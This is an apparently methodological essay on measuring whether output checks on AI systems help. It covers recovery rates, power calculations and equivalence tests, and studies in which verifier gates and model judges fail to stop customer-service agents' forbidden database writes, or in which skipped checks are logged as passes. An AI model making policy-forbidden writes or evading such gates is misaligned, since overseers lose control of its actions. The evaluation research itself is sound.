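Without a second source, the assistant had little chance of noticing. In one case, the record originally gave 20–40% as the time that a warehouse near an airport could save, but an edit replaced the figure with "a significant amount". The assistant gave that phrase as its answer and, on review, judged the answer well supported, which it was by the edited record. In two thirds of the cases where a planted wrong value led to a wrong answer, the assistant noticed no problem until it learned that the answer was wrong.

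Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, which favours redundancy. If the same model writes the tool description and the guide, it may make the same mistake in both, and the second source then makes the error more convincing.

### Human readers

People can miss obvious errors in AI output even after a warning. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, first on their own and then with an AI model's scores and reasons in view. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. The analysis used 26 of these planted errors, all of which a viewer could verify from the video.

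The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest the scale allows.

Ordinary users may catch fewer errors than the experts did. The researchers had told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores. The experts had also already scored every video themselves, so they could compare the AI's scores with their own. However, they agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so some who accepted a planted score may simply have thought it was fair.

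Dong and colleagues also report that the experts rarely revised their ratings, changing 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. This doesn't show that the experts failed to repair errors they noticed, because the ratings they could revise were their own, made before they saw the AI's. An expert who had given a video a 2 and then saw the AI give it a 5 could reject the error by leaving the 2 alone. The experiment therefore provides an estimate of d for these readers but very little information about q.

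*EduPanel* had no novice group, so it can't show whether experts notice more errors than novices. It does show that experts can miss an error when they lack the specific knowledge to catch it. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. Sorting users into experts and novices by job title could therefore hide whether they know the particular fact, which is the difference that matters.

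Readers who don't know whether an answer is correct can look it up. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 US adults to rate the accuracy of AI answers to general questions, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Each answer was correct or contained a minor or major falsehood. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran their own searches.

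Without search results, the average ratings were 3.98 for correct answers, 3.66 for minor falsehoods and 3.01 for major ones. Showing results on the page lowered the ratings of false answers to 3.37 and 2.65, while the rating of correct answers stayed about the same. When people searched for themselves, this lowered their ratings of false answers by about as much, to 3.42 and 2.63, and also raised their rating of correct answers to 4.16.

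These are average ratings, not catch rates, so they can't be used as values of d. An average of 3.4 could mean that everyone had slight doubts, or that some readers were sure the claim was false and others believed it. Still, the minor falsehoods scored above the middle of the scale even though about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Having the evidence on the screen was not enough for many readers to reject a small error. The experiment also asked people to judge accuracy, which readers doing another task may never do.

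Nahar and colleagues found that people who enjoy analytical thinking rated major falsehoods lower than other people did but rated minor ones about the same. The analytical thinkers were more confident in their ratings throughout. Asking users how sure they are that they would catch an error may therefore tell an evaluator little about whether they would.

### When the check changes the user

The recovery rate may depend on the check itself, if users verify an output less once they know that it has passed a check.

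Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, describe a related effect in AI agents that they call verification displacement, in which an agent follows a supplied procedure and skips a check of its answer that it would otherwise have made. They compared agents with and without skills (documents that teach an agent a procedure) and looked for tasks that an agent solved without skills but failed with them.

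In one study, skills turned 81 successes into failures on questions about financial documents. Only three of these failures involved a skipped check, and in all three the agent had also misread its source. In 59 cases, the skill led the agent to misread or misinterpret its input. One agent had correctly read a 1934 spending figure as 549, but used 949 after following a skill's directions. A single author classified the failures, and each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so some of the 81 may be due to chance. The study names skipped checks as a mechanism but provides little evidence that they are common. Skills also differ from output checks because they tell an agent how to work and don't certify that anything is correct.

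Another of their findings may matter more for output checks. In 14 of the 81 cases, the agent never opened a skill, but the short skill descriptions in its instructions seem to have changed its answer. One agent gave the same wrong figure for a customs duty with three different sets of skills, without opening any skill. A note that a check has approved every tool description could influence an agent in the same way.

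No participants in these studies were told that a check had approved the output, and Dong and colleagues told theirs the opposite. The closest evidence comes from the radiologists discussed earlier, who found fewer of the cancers that the software left unmarked when they used it than when they worked without it. A direct test would be to give two groups the same outputs and tell only one group that the outputs had passed a check.

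If the check does change the user's behaviour, the formula for the end-to-end effect needs separate recovery rates for the two conditions. With c_off for the rate without the check and c_on for the rate with it, the effect of a repairing check is

end-to-end effect = e·(1 − c_off) − (e − V)·(1 − c_on)

In the tool library, the check cuts defective descriptions from 20% to 6%. An agent that recovers from 95% of defects fails 1.0% of its tasks without the check and 0.3% with it, if its recovery rate stays the same. If the check causes that rate to drop to about 83%, the gain disappears. At 70%, the agent fails 1.8% of its tasks, which is worse than without the check.

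Lost vigilance is much less of a risk for an agent that recovers from only 20% of defects. It fails 16% of its tasks without the check. With the check, it would fail 6% even if it stopped correcting errors altogether. Because this check removes 70% of defects, lost vigilance can make the check harmful only for agents that recover from more than 70% of defects without it. A trial is also most likely to find an effect near zero for these agents.

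## Finding out why a measured effect is near zero

When a trial finds almost no difference with the check on or off, the users may be correcting the errors themselves, but there are at least seven other possible causes. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart. In the tool library, the repairing check adds 11.2 percentage points for the agent that recovers from 20% of defects. That gain falls below one point if only 1% of the descriptions are defective, if the check catches 5% of defects instead of 80%, if the system repairs 5% of the caught defects instead of 90%, if the agent recovers from 95% of defects, or if the agent completes only one task in 20 even with a sound description.

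A check may show almost no effect because users fix all the errors themselves, in which case a team could sensibly switch it off. It may also show no effect because it never ran, and then it needs fixing before anyone judges it. To tell such cases apart, an evaluator needs logs that trace each output from the model to the final result.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
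| Few defects | People who inspect a random sample of unchecked outputs find almost none | The sample contains many errors that would make the task fail |
| The check did not run | The log has fewer completed checks than outputs, or records skips as passes | Every output has a completed check |
| Poor detection or harmful false alarms | The check passes most known defects, or its rewrites spoil sound outputs | The check flags most known defects and few sound outputs |
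| A repair lost before use | The check corrected an error, but the consumer's input still contains it or has a gap | The consumer's input contains the corrected version |
| Recovery by the consumer | With the check off, the consumer receives defects, repairs them and succeeds | With the check off, most tasks with a delivered defect fail |
| A consumer that fails even with sound output | Most tasks fail even when the output is sound | Nearly all tasks with sound output succeed |
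| An insensitive outcome measure | Results known to be right and results known to be wrong get similar scores | Wrong results score clearly lower |
| Too few trials | The confidence interval includes effects large enough to matter | The interval excludes them |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The one in the last row is the quickest to test because it needs only the trial's results. The others are listed in the order an output moves through the system, so it makes sense to test them in that order.

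### Whether there were defects and whether the check ran

To estimate the defect rate, people have to inspect a random sample of outputs produced with the check off. The check's own alarms can't replace this sample. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) gives three reasons why a count of violations can be zero: the software tested the condition and nothing violated it, nothing could violate it, or the software never tested it.

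Jeon's main example is a release gate, a set of automated checks that a new version of a program must pass before release. The program in this case detected certain conditions in stored sensor data. On one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although it had completed neither of its two checks for false alarms and only six of its eight consistency checks. One database was not ready, so every check that read it ended in an error. The gate dropped those cases, counted violations among the rest and found none. It kept passing new versions for about two weeks.

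The repaired gate compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It also has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The next run completed the same six of eight checks and failed. Jeon recommends testing any such gate with an input for which no checks run, because a rule that only counts violations would pass that input. The system is private and anonymised, so outsiders can't verify the account, but they can easily look for the same fault in other systems.

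Skipped checks distort a trial more when the system skips mostly bad outputs. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, studied an AI agent that builds interactive artifacts on request. Some of its checks load the finished build in a browser and test it. Across four runs, the system skipped these checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but only one of 972 acceptable ones, always because it classified the build as unsafe to test. It recorded every skip as a pass, so even a perfect check of this kind could catch only about 84% of the broken builds.

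The skip rate for broken builds was about 16% in each of the four runs, though the runs may share some builds. Skips at this rate would weaken a check without making it useless. If the tool library's check skipped 16% of the defective descriptions, its benefit to the weaker agent would fall from 11.2 points to about 9.4.

### Whether the check can tell good output from bad

Xu also tested whether 13 of the agent's checks could separate broken builds from acceptable ones. A build counted as broken if a model judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work. For each check, Xu subtracted the share of acceptable builds it flagged from the share of broken builds it flagged. If the difference is zero, a flag from that check provides no information about whether the build works.

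Only two checks clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones. The better one flagged 27% of broken builds and 5% of acceptable ones. Two more gave borderline results that were not significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests at once. Without a correction, 13 independent, useless checks would have about an even chance of producing at least one apparent effect at the usual 5% threshold.

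The other nine checks had effects indistinguishable from zero, for different reasons. Three flagged at least 96% of the builds in both groups, so a flag did almost nothing to tell the groups apart. Another three flagged a minority of each group at similar rates, and a larger sample might reveal a small difference. The remaining three never flagged any builds.

A check may never fire because there was nothing for it to find. Xu could rule this out for the blank-screen detector, because human reviewers had labelled 90 builds as blank and the detector flagged none of them. The detector samples a sparse grid of points and reports a blank screen only if they all have nearly the same colour. Xu had no such labels for document-language, the third check that never fired, so the builds may have had no problems of that kind, or the check may be unable to detect them.

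Despite these results, the nine checks may still detect what their developers built them to detect. A check might reliably find a fault that doesn't affect whether users can use the build, which would be an error but not a defect. The labels also depend partly on the model judge, whose mistakes could hide a real difference. The judge's records are of limited help in finding those mistakes, because it recorded no issue for 32.5% of its rejections.

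Xu calculates that in normal use, if 10% of builds were broken, even the best of these checks would correctly flag 2.7% of all builds and wrongly flag 4.3%. A system that rewrote every flagged build would rewrite more good builds than bad ones, and the result would depend heavily on how often a rewrite spoils a good build.

### Whether the repair reached the consumer

A check's log can record a correction that never reaches the consumer. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, the program caught 266 errors, but 87 of them still left a gap in the report because the next agent didn't carry the correction forward. An evaluator who read only the program's log would have counted all 266 as repaired.

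In the final reports, the share of planted errors that survived fell by 44.5 percentage points, but the share that ended up correct rose by only 27.4 points, from 26.6% to 54.0%. Whether a missing figure counts as a repair depends on the task. It may stop a reader from relying on a false number, but it doesn't help a reader who needs the true one. False alarms played almost no part, because the program rejected a correct value in only one of its 266 interventions.

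To find lost repairs, an evaluator has to save the exact text the consumer received and compare it with the correction. In the tool library, the system might correct a description while the agent keeps reading an old copy. The trial would then compare two groups of agents that read the same descriptions.

### What happens after delivery

If the repaired output did arrive, the next step is to examine the consumer's work with the check off for signs of recovery, such as a failed call followed by a corrected one. A correct result alone doesn't show recovery, because the consumer may never have relied on the faulty part, as with the assistant that had a second source in its memory.

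A consumer may also fail for reasons the check can't affect. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which they handle customer requests for a simulated airline or shop. The agents change records in a database and must follow a written policy. Im tested three gates meant to prevent forbidden writes, which are database changes made when the agent should have made none.

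In a preliminary run without the gates, the agent completed 36% of the airline tasks. In the main experiment, forbidden writes occurred in 19.3% of the attempts at airline tasks without gates. Even gates that stopped every forbidden write would therefore have left most of the failures. An evaluator can measure this limit directly by giving human-verified outputs to the consumer and counting how often it still fails.

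The outcome measure can also hide a benefit. Im scored the episodes both by comparing the final database with the correct one and by asking a model judge to read the transcript. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden writes in a sample of 120 episodes. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed 10 or 11 of them, whether or not it had the policy. A team relying on this judge would have seen almost no benefit from a gate that prevented all 11.

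The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of episodes, so repeating the measurement would not have exposed the problem. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct.

Singh and Pawar's quality score has a similar weakness. The model that scored the reports didn't have the correct figures, so it could reward consistency but not accuracy. The average score also rose from 4.16 with no check to 4.44 with the late check, even though the late check couldn't correct anything. That rise is larger than the drop from 4.16 to 3.93 with checks after each agent, so the drop is weak evidence that those checks lowered quality.

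An evaluator can find out how much a measure varies by chance by comparing two runs of the same condition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, where both samples come from the same model, so any difference must be noise. An evaluator can also plant errors to check that the measure responds to them, because a measure that doesn't can't show the benefit of removing real errors.

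### A trial with several explanations

Im's gates did not significantly reduce forbidden writes and, judging from the records, the reasons seem to differ between the two settings. The experiment had 2,160 episodes, but the main test compared only the 540 without gates and the 540 with all three.

In the first gate, verification, a model reviews each proposed write. By itself, this gate only records any objection and lets the write proceed. The second gate, correction, returns the objection to the agent, which gets up to two more attempts before the last draft goes through. Only the third gate, safe termination, can block a write that still fails.

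In the shop, there were few defects to prevent, since only two of 240 episodes without gates contained a forbidden write. The gates could still do harm by blocking legitimate requests. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, only the episode without gates had the right outcome (a write if the task called for one, and none otherwise) in 17 pairs, and only the episode with gates had it in four. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

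Im traced two of the shop episodes in which the gates had rejected valid requests. The verifier received a shortened record of the conversation that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode, the order's status came at character 950, so the verifier repeatedly objected that nothing confirmed it. In the other, the shortened record left out the step in which the customer proved their identity. Im calls this missing evidence a possible cause and did not measure how much of the overall result it explains.

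Missing evidence can explain why the gates rejected valid requests, but it doesn't easily explain why they failed to stop forbidden ones, because a verifier that rejects writes for lack of evidence should stop more forbidden writes as well. In the airline setting, poor detection seems a more likely explanation. The verifier was GPT-4.1 mini with the policy, and the same model with the same policy passed all 11 confirmed forbidden writes when it acted as the judge. The gates also ended only 15 episodes. This remains a hypothesis, because reviewing one proposed write differs from judging a whole conversation. Im has released the records needed to test it by counting how often the verifier approved a forbidden write.

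The airline trial may also have been too small. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, Im's figures imply that forbidden writes fell from 31 to 24 in 150 episodes. That drop could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real reduction of nearly five percentage points.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference significant if a check with no effect would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A small trial will often miss that threshold even if the check works. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Statistics notes*, warned that misreading non-significant results was a greater problem than overrating significant but unimportant ones.

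A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) criticised a medical trial whose researchers concluded that removing the adenoids was not effective against further ear infections, even though the trial's 95% interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%.

Suppose the team with the tool library finds that the agent fails five of 500 tasks without the check and two of 500 with it. The estimated gain is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.0 by Newcombe's method, which Xu also used because it works when a count is zero. The result is not significant, but the team can't conclude that the check does nothing, because it might do slight harm or save two tasks in every hundred.

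Repeating a small trial and getting another non-significant result doesn't show that the true effect is near zero. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can almost always "replicate" a null result this way if their samples are small enough.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Before the trial, the team should work out the smallest effect that would change its decision. It can then choose a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting that effect. This chance is the trial's power, which researchers often set at 80%.

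Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions a model evaluation needs. For two separate groups of tasks that either succeed or fail, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of tasks in each group, p₁ is the failure rate without the check, and p₂ is the failure rate with it. 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The table applies the formula to two agents in the tool library.

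| Agent's recovery rate | Failures without the check | Failures with the check | Tasks per group | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.3% | about 2,060 | 21 without, 6 with |
| 0.20 | 16% | 4.8% | about 113 | 18 without, 5 with |

The check removes 70% of failures in both cases, and both trials need roughly 20 failures in the group without the check. The trial with the stronger agent needs about 18 times as many tasks because that agent rarely fails. With only 113 tasks per group, a standard exact test would need at least six failures without the check and none with it to reach significance. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks would produce six or more failures in about one in a thousand such trials.

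The formula is an approximation. A slightly different version in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives 2,068 and 116. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can do the calculation by formula or simulation.

Giving both groups the same tasks can reduce how many you need, because some tasks are hard with or without the check and that difficulty cancels out in the comparison. A correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of the difference, according to Miller's formula for paired comparisons. The reduction depends on how consistently the agent behaves, since tasks it fails at random add noise to both groups.

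### Tasks that are not independent

These sample sizes assume that the tasks are independent. In the tool library, tasks that use the same tool share its description, so one defect in that description can spoil all of them. If 2,060 tasks used 206 tools, with ten tasks per tool, and each group of ten always succeeded or failed together, the trial would contain only 206 independent observations.

Results within a group are usually partly dependent on each other. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which measure this dependence and widen the confidence interval accordingly. On three widely used language model tests, clustered standard errors were between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones. The largest ratio came from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. At that ratio, the test provides about as much information as 1,030 independent questions.

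Repeating the same tasks helps only up to a point, because it averages out the agent's randomness but can't show how the check performs on other tasks. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further repeats would reduce it only to about 6.6.

Im's 2,160 episodes provide less evidence than their number suggests because they consist of 90 tasks, each run 24 times across the different gates and agents. Im therefore treated the task as the unit of analysis. Im calculated the difference between each task's results with and without gates, then compared the sum of these differences with sums obtained by randomly reversing their signs. If the gates have no effect, the observed sum should look like one of the random ones.

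### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A trial can show that a check's effect is smaller than the team cares about, but no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. The team first sets limits, such as a gain or loss of one percentage point. It then uses one test to try to rule out a loss of at least one point, and another to try to rule out a gain of at least one point. If the team can rule out both at the 5% level, it can treat the effect as too small to matter.

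A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer, showing equivalence only if it lies entirely within the limits. In the trial with 500 tasks per group, the interval runs from −0.4 to 1.7 points, so the trial has shown neither a real effect nor the absence of a worthwhile one. Lakens calls this result undetermined. With limits of two points, the same data would have shown equivalence, so the team must set the limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose limits that give the answer it wants.

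An effect can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. A very large trial might show a gain of 0.2 points with an interval from 0.1 to 0.3. A team that treats effects smaller than one point as negligible could conclude that the check works and still reasonably remove it.

If the team only wants to know whether it can safely remove the check, it can just test whether it can rule out a worthwhile gain. It doesn't need to rule out a loss, because harm would be another reason to remove the check.

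Showing that two groups are equivalent can take even more tasks than showing that they differ. If the agent fails 1% of its tasks with or without the check, a trial needs about 1,700 tasks per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within one percentage point of zero. Showing that it is within half a point takes about 6,800. Both figures assume that the true effect is zero. If the true effect is a gain of 0.7 points, showing that the gain is below one point takes about 8,900 tasks per group.

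Testing whether the check removes defects takes far less work. The check cuts the share of defective descriptions from 20% to 6%, and by the formula above, detecting that drop requires about 87 descriptions with the check and 87 without it. This test would show whether the near-zero result comes from a check that leaves the defects in place, but not how much the team's own agent benefits.

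## Testing the same check with different users

A check that barely changes one agent's success rate may still help other users. To find out, an evaluator can give the same outputs, checked and unchecked, to users who differ in how well they correct errors. This is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, here the check and the user's ability to self-correct.

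### Setting up the experiment

The evaluator first has the model generate one set of outputs, such as the 1,000 descriptions in the tool library, and saves it unedited. The evaluator then runs the check once on a copy, has the system repair what the check flags, and saves the result as a second version. Neither version changes after that. If the model wrote new descriptions for each agent, one agent might do worse only because it received more defects.

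In *LEARNING BY DOING*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) froze their inputs this way when they tested skills that their company's software had compiled from an agent's successful runs. They exported the skills to a file so the software couldn't revise them partway through. They also ran the agents with and without skills at the same time, because online model services change between runs.

Results can drift even when nobody changes the model. When Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, repeated tests of small models on their own computer with the same software and tasks, average scores changed by up to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale. An evaluator who tested with the check one week and without it the next could mistake such a change for an effect of the check.

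Every user then gets both versions. The users can be several agents of different ability, or one agent run with self-correction enabled and then restricted. Comparing several agents is closer to the choice a team faces when it replaces a model, but agents differ in much more than their recovery rate. Restricting one agent keeps the model the same but changes the conditions it works under. Agents can start afresh with each version, but people remember what they have read, so each person should see only one version of each output, with the versions rotated across people.

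The table shows the failure rates for the tool library with the agent that recovers from 95% of defects and always succeeds when given a sound description.

| Self-correction | Fails with check off | Fails with check on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| Enabled | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7 points |

The first row, which measures the defect reduction V, shows that the check works. If it had removed almost no defects, both differences would be close to zero. A team that saw only the 0.7 points might conclude that the check hardly works.

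### Reading the interaction

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the table, the check's effect is 13.3 points larger when the agent can't correct errors, which is a strong interaction. But the check removes 70% of the failures in both rows, so an evaluator who compares failure ratios would find no interaction.

Odds ratios lead to a similar conclusion. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The check multiplies these odds by 0.26 when self-correction is restricted and by 0.30 when it is enabled. Logistic regression, a standard method for success-or-failure outcomes, works with odds, so it would estimate only a small interaction here, even though one agent gains 20 times as many points as the other.

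These results don't contradict each other, but the decision to keep the check should depend on the difference in points, which gives the number of tasks saved per hundred. The ratio helps test whether the agent recovers equally well from all defects. In the earlier case, the agent recovers from 95% of the defects that the check catches or introduces but only 20% of those it misses. With self-correction enabled, the check lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3.3%, a cut of 17.5% instead of 70%. A smaller percentage cut like this suggests that the agent and the check fix the same errors, or that the agent works less carefully when the check is on. Evaluators should report all four failure rates so that readers can calculate the comparison they need.

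### Restricting self-correction

No restriction removes self-correction and leaves everything else alone.

| Restriction | Self-correction it prevents | Other things it may change |
|---|---|---|
| No retries after a failed call | Reading the error message and calling again | The agent fails whenever a tool times out |
| No running of code | Testing the finished work | The agent can't find ordinary bugs of its own |
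| No access to the source | Comparing a description with the tool's code or a guide | The agent may lose information the task requires |

A restriction also has to match the defect. A ban on retries stops the agent from fixing a wrong parameter name after the first call fails. It doesn't stop the agent from recovering when the description wrongly says the tool searches cloud files, because that call succeeds. To prevent that recovery, the evaluator would have to remove anything the agent could compare the results with.

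The evaluator should confirm that the restriction worked before comparing the arms (groups) of the experiment. *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar check. It used the same LLM to propose scientific rules throughout, varied the strength of the program that screened them, and required a preliminary test that the three strengths differed in what they filtered out. In the tool library, the evaluator can read the records of restricted agents that received defective descriptions and count how many still recovered. If 30% did, the restricted arms would show a gain of 9.8 points instead of 14.

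An agent without retries also gets fewer attempts, which could affect the results by itself. *DeFAb* (2026) describes a planned study that addresses this by having a model revise its first proposal with or without feedback from a checker, under the same limits on calls and output. An evaluator could likewise give the restricted agent a second attempt but withhold the error message, though some second attempts will succeed by luck.

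Researchers can also leave the agent unrestricted and score its first complete solution before and after the agent checks it, as Luo and colleagues did. This avoids the side effects of a restriction but misses earlier corrections. For example, a coding agent that got a parameter name wrong would usually fix it long before it had a complete solution.

### Whether to tell the user about the check

To measure only the benefit of better outputs, the evaluator should keep users from knowing which outputs the check has inspected. A user who knows about the check may verify less, and the experiment would then combine that change with the effect of the repairs. The instructions should be identical in all arms, and repaired outputs should look like the others. A rewritten description that is much longer than its neighbours could reveal the check even if the instructions don't mention it.

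An experiment on an AI agent that searches for security holes illustrates the difference. An earlier study had switched off a model verifier and a set of fixed acceptance rules together, so it couldn't show which of them had produced the result. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) reports a follow-up that switched each on and off separately, in 40 runs across four arms. The paper lists as a limitation that a sentence in the agent's configuration disclosed whether the verifier was on, so any effect of the verifier might come from the agent reading that sentence. The acceptance rules worked outside the agent's instructions, and the record of each verdict listed which rules had applied, so any effect of the rules can't come from the agent reading about them.

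If real users will see a "verified" label, hiding the check from test users gives the wrong result, because users' reaction to the label is part of the check's effect. The evaluator can run the test with and without the label to measure that reaction. With human users, it is safer to vary the label only on outputs that have passed the check, because telling people that unchecked outputs have passed would deceive them and could harm them if they act on the outputs. An alerting check can't be hidden, since it works only through its warnings.

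### Users who fail even with sound output

Weaker users should gain more from a check because they recover from fewer defects, but they may also fail more often even when the output is sound. If the agent that recovers from 20% of defects succeeds on only half of its tasks with a sound description, its gain falls from 11.2 points to 5.6. An agent that always succeeds with a sound description and recovers from 60% of defects also gains 5.6 points, so the same gain can mean that the user recovers from many defects without the check or that it often fails for reasons the check can't fix.

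The evaluator can separate these cases by adding a perfect-output arm, in which people correct every defect in the saved outputs before users receive them. The table shows four agents with the same check.

| Recovery rate | Success with perfect output | Success with check off | Success with check on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 42.0% | 47.6% | 5.6 points |
| 0.40 | 90% | 79.2% | 86.8% | 7.6 points |
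| 0.60 | 100% | 92.0% | 97.6% | 5.6 points |
| 0.95 | 100% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.7 points |

The gain rises and then falls as the agents get better, although the check and the descriptions are the same for all of them. An evaluator who tested only the two weakest agents would conclude that better agents gain more from the check. For all four agents, the check closes 70% of the gap between unchecked and perfect output. The weakest agent's gap is only eight points, and its other 50 points of failure would remain even with a flawless check.

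Perfect output also helps detect side effects of a restriction. Suppose banning retries lowers the agent's success with perfect descriptions from 100% to 90%. The ban has then broken something besides self-correction, and the measured gain falls from 14 points to 12.6. Dividing by 0.9 recovers the 14 points, provided the extra failures are unrelated to the defects. With three versions of the output and two levels of self-correction, the experiment has six arms.

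Correcting 1,000 descriptions by hand takes a lot of work, so a team may have to correct only a random sample of tasks. The reviewers will probably miss some defects too, in which case the arm shows the best output those reviewers could produce.

### Agents that produce the output they use

In many published comparisons, the weaker model also produces the work that the check inspects, so the defect rate changes along with the user. Suppose each agent writes its own tool descriptions, and the weaker model makes errors in 40% of them while the stronger model makes errors in 20%. If both agents recover from 20% of defects, the same check would improve the weaker agent's result by about 22.8 points and the stronger agent's by about 11.2. An evaluator could easily attribute the larger gain to poor self-correction, even though it comes entirely from the extra defects.

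In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a model verifier on the 50 airline tasks in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Im used. The verifier reads the whole conversation before each proposed change to the database. It either allows the change or blocks it and explains what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it in all four attempts. In the main comparison, each agent had a verifier built on the same model.

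| Agent and verifier | Success without verifier | Success with verifier | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4-mini | 20% | 36% | 16 points | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 12 points | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 12 points | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 6 points | 21% |

The weakest agent, GPT 5.4-mini, gained the most points. Kang and colleagues explain that it broke the policy more often, so the verifier had more violations to catch. The verifier removed about a fifth of each agent's failures, which fits their explanation. The results don't show that weaker agents are worse at recovering from a given error, because each agent faced its own errors.

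The verifier also changed from row to row. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 worked with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini verifier and gained 6 points, or three tasks. The weaker agent gained 16 points, or eight tasks, with the same verifier, so holding the verifier fixed widens the gap between their gains. But the two agents still proposed different actions, so this comparison can't separate the defect rate from the recovery rate either.

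Kang and colleagues tested whether the agent could do the verifier's job itself. They returned each proposed change to GPT 5.4 to recheck, using the verifier's policy and checklist. Its success rate rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% with the separate verifier. This suggests that a separate check helps more than a prompt to self-correct, but the difference is four tasks with one model.

An evaluator could apply the frozen design by saving a conversation up to the point where one agent proposes a forbidden change, then having several agents continue from there, with and without the verifier's objection. This would show how well each agent responds to the same error, but not how often each agent makes such errors.

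### Evidence from harnesses

No published study described here tests a single check on frozen outputs with users of different ability. The closest evidence is about harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and determines when its work is finished.

Wang and Huang switched six completion checks on and off for four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. When a model signaled that it had finished, the checks tested conditions such as whether the required output files existed. The checks raised the average score by 0.080 for the smallest model and 0.117 for the next, but changed it by only 0.003 and −0.004 for the two largest. This looks like the expected pattern of weaker models gaining more.

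The evidence for that pattern is weak. Each comparison used 18 tasks, and every confidence interval included zero. For the smallest model, the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.32, so the checks might have helped a lot or done harm. The largest model already scored 0.98 without the checks, so it had almost no room to improve. The clearest sign that the checks had any effect came from the model with 1.9 billion parameters. Without them, it left no files in three tasks, but with them it left at least one file in every task.

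Wang and Huang also compared five complete harnesses, and they describe three ways that such a comparison can show a false trend. If one harness fails with every model, the gap between the best and worst harness will seem to grow as the models improve. If the strongest models solve nearly every task, the gap between two good harnesses will seem to shrink. A model from a different family in the middle of the range can create a peak. They recommend including some tasks that the strongest model can't solve and testing at least two model families at every size. They decline to say whether harnesses matter more or less for larger models.

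Tests with larger models give mixed results. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 300 software repair tasks with a simple harness and with OpenCode, a more elaborate one. In the Qwen family, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points (18 tasks) for the weakest model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) for the strongest, a decline small enough that chance could account for part of it. In the DeepSeek family, the advantage was small for the weakest model, larger for the middle ones, and 0.6 points for the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use the extra features and a very strong one doesn't need them.

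On open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program from scratch, they found roughly the opposite, with only the more capable models making good use of OpenCode. A consumer may need a certain level of skill before it can act on help, just as an agent must be able to repair errors before warnings are useful to it. But OpenCode differs from the simple harness in its tools, its handling of long conversations and much else, so we can't tell from these results how an output check alone would behave.

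### Evidence from skills

Agent skills are more like the tool library because the agent reads them before doing its task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had three models search a collection of about 34,000 skills, none of them written for the test tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 35.4% without skills to 38.4% with the retrieved skills, while Kimi K2.5's fell from 21.8% to 19.8% and Qwen3.5's fell from 20.5% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills.

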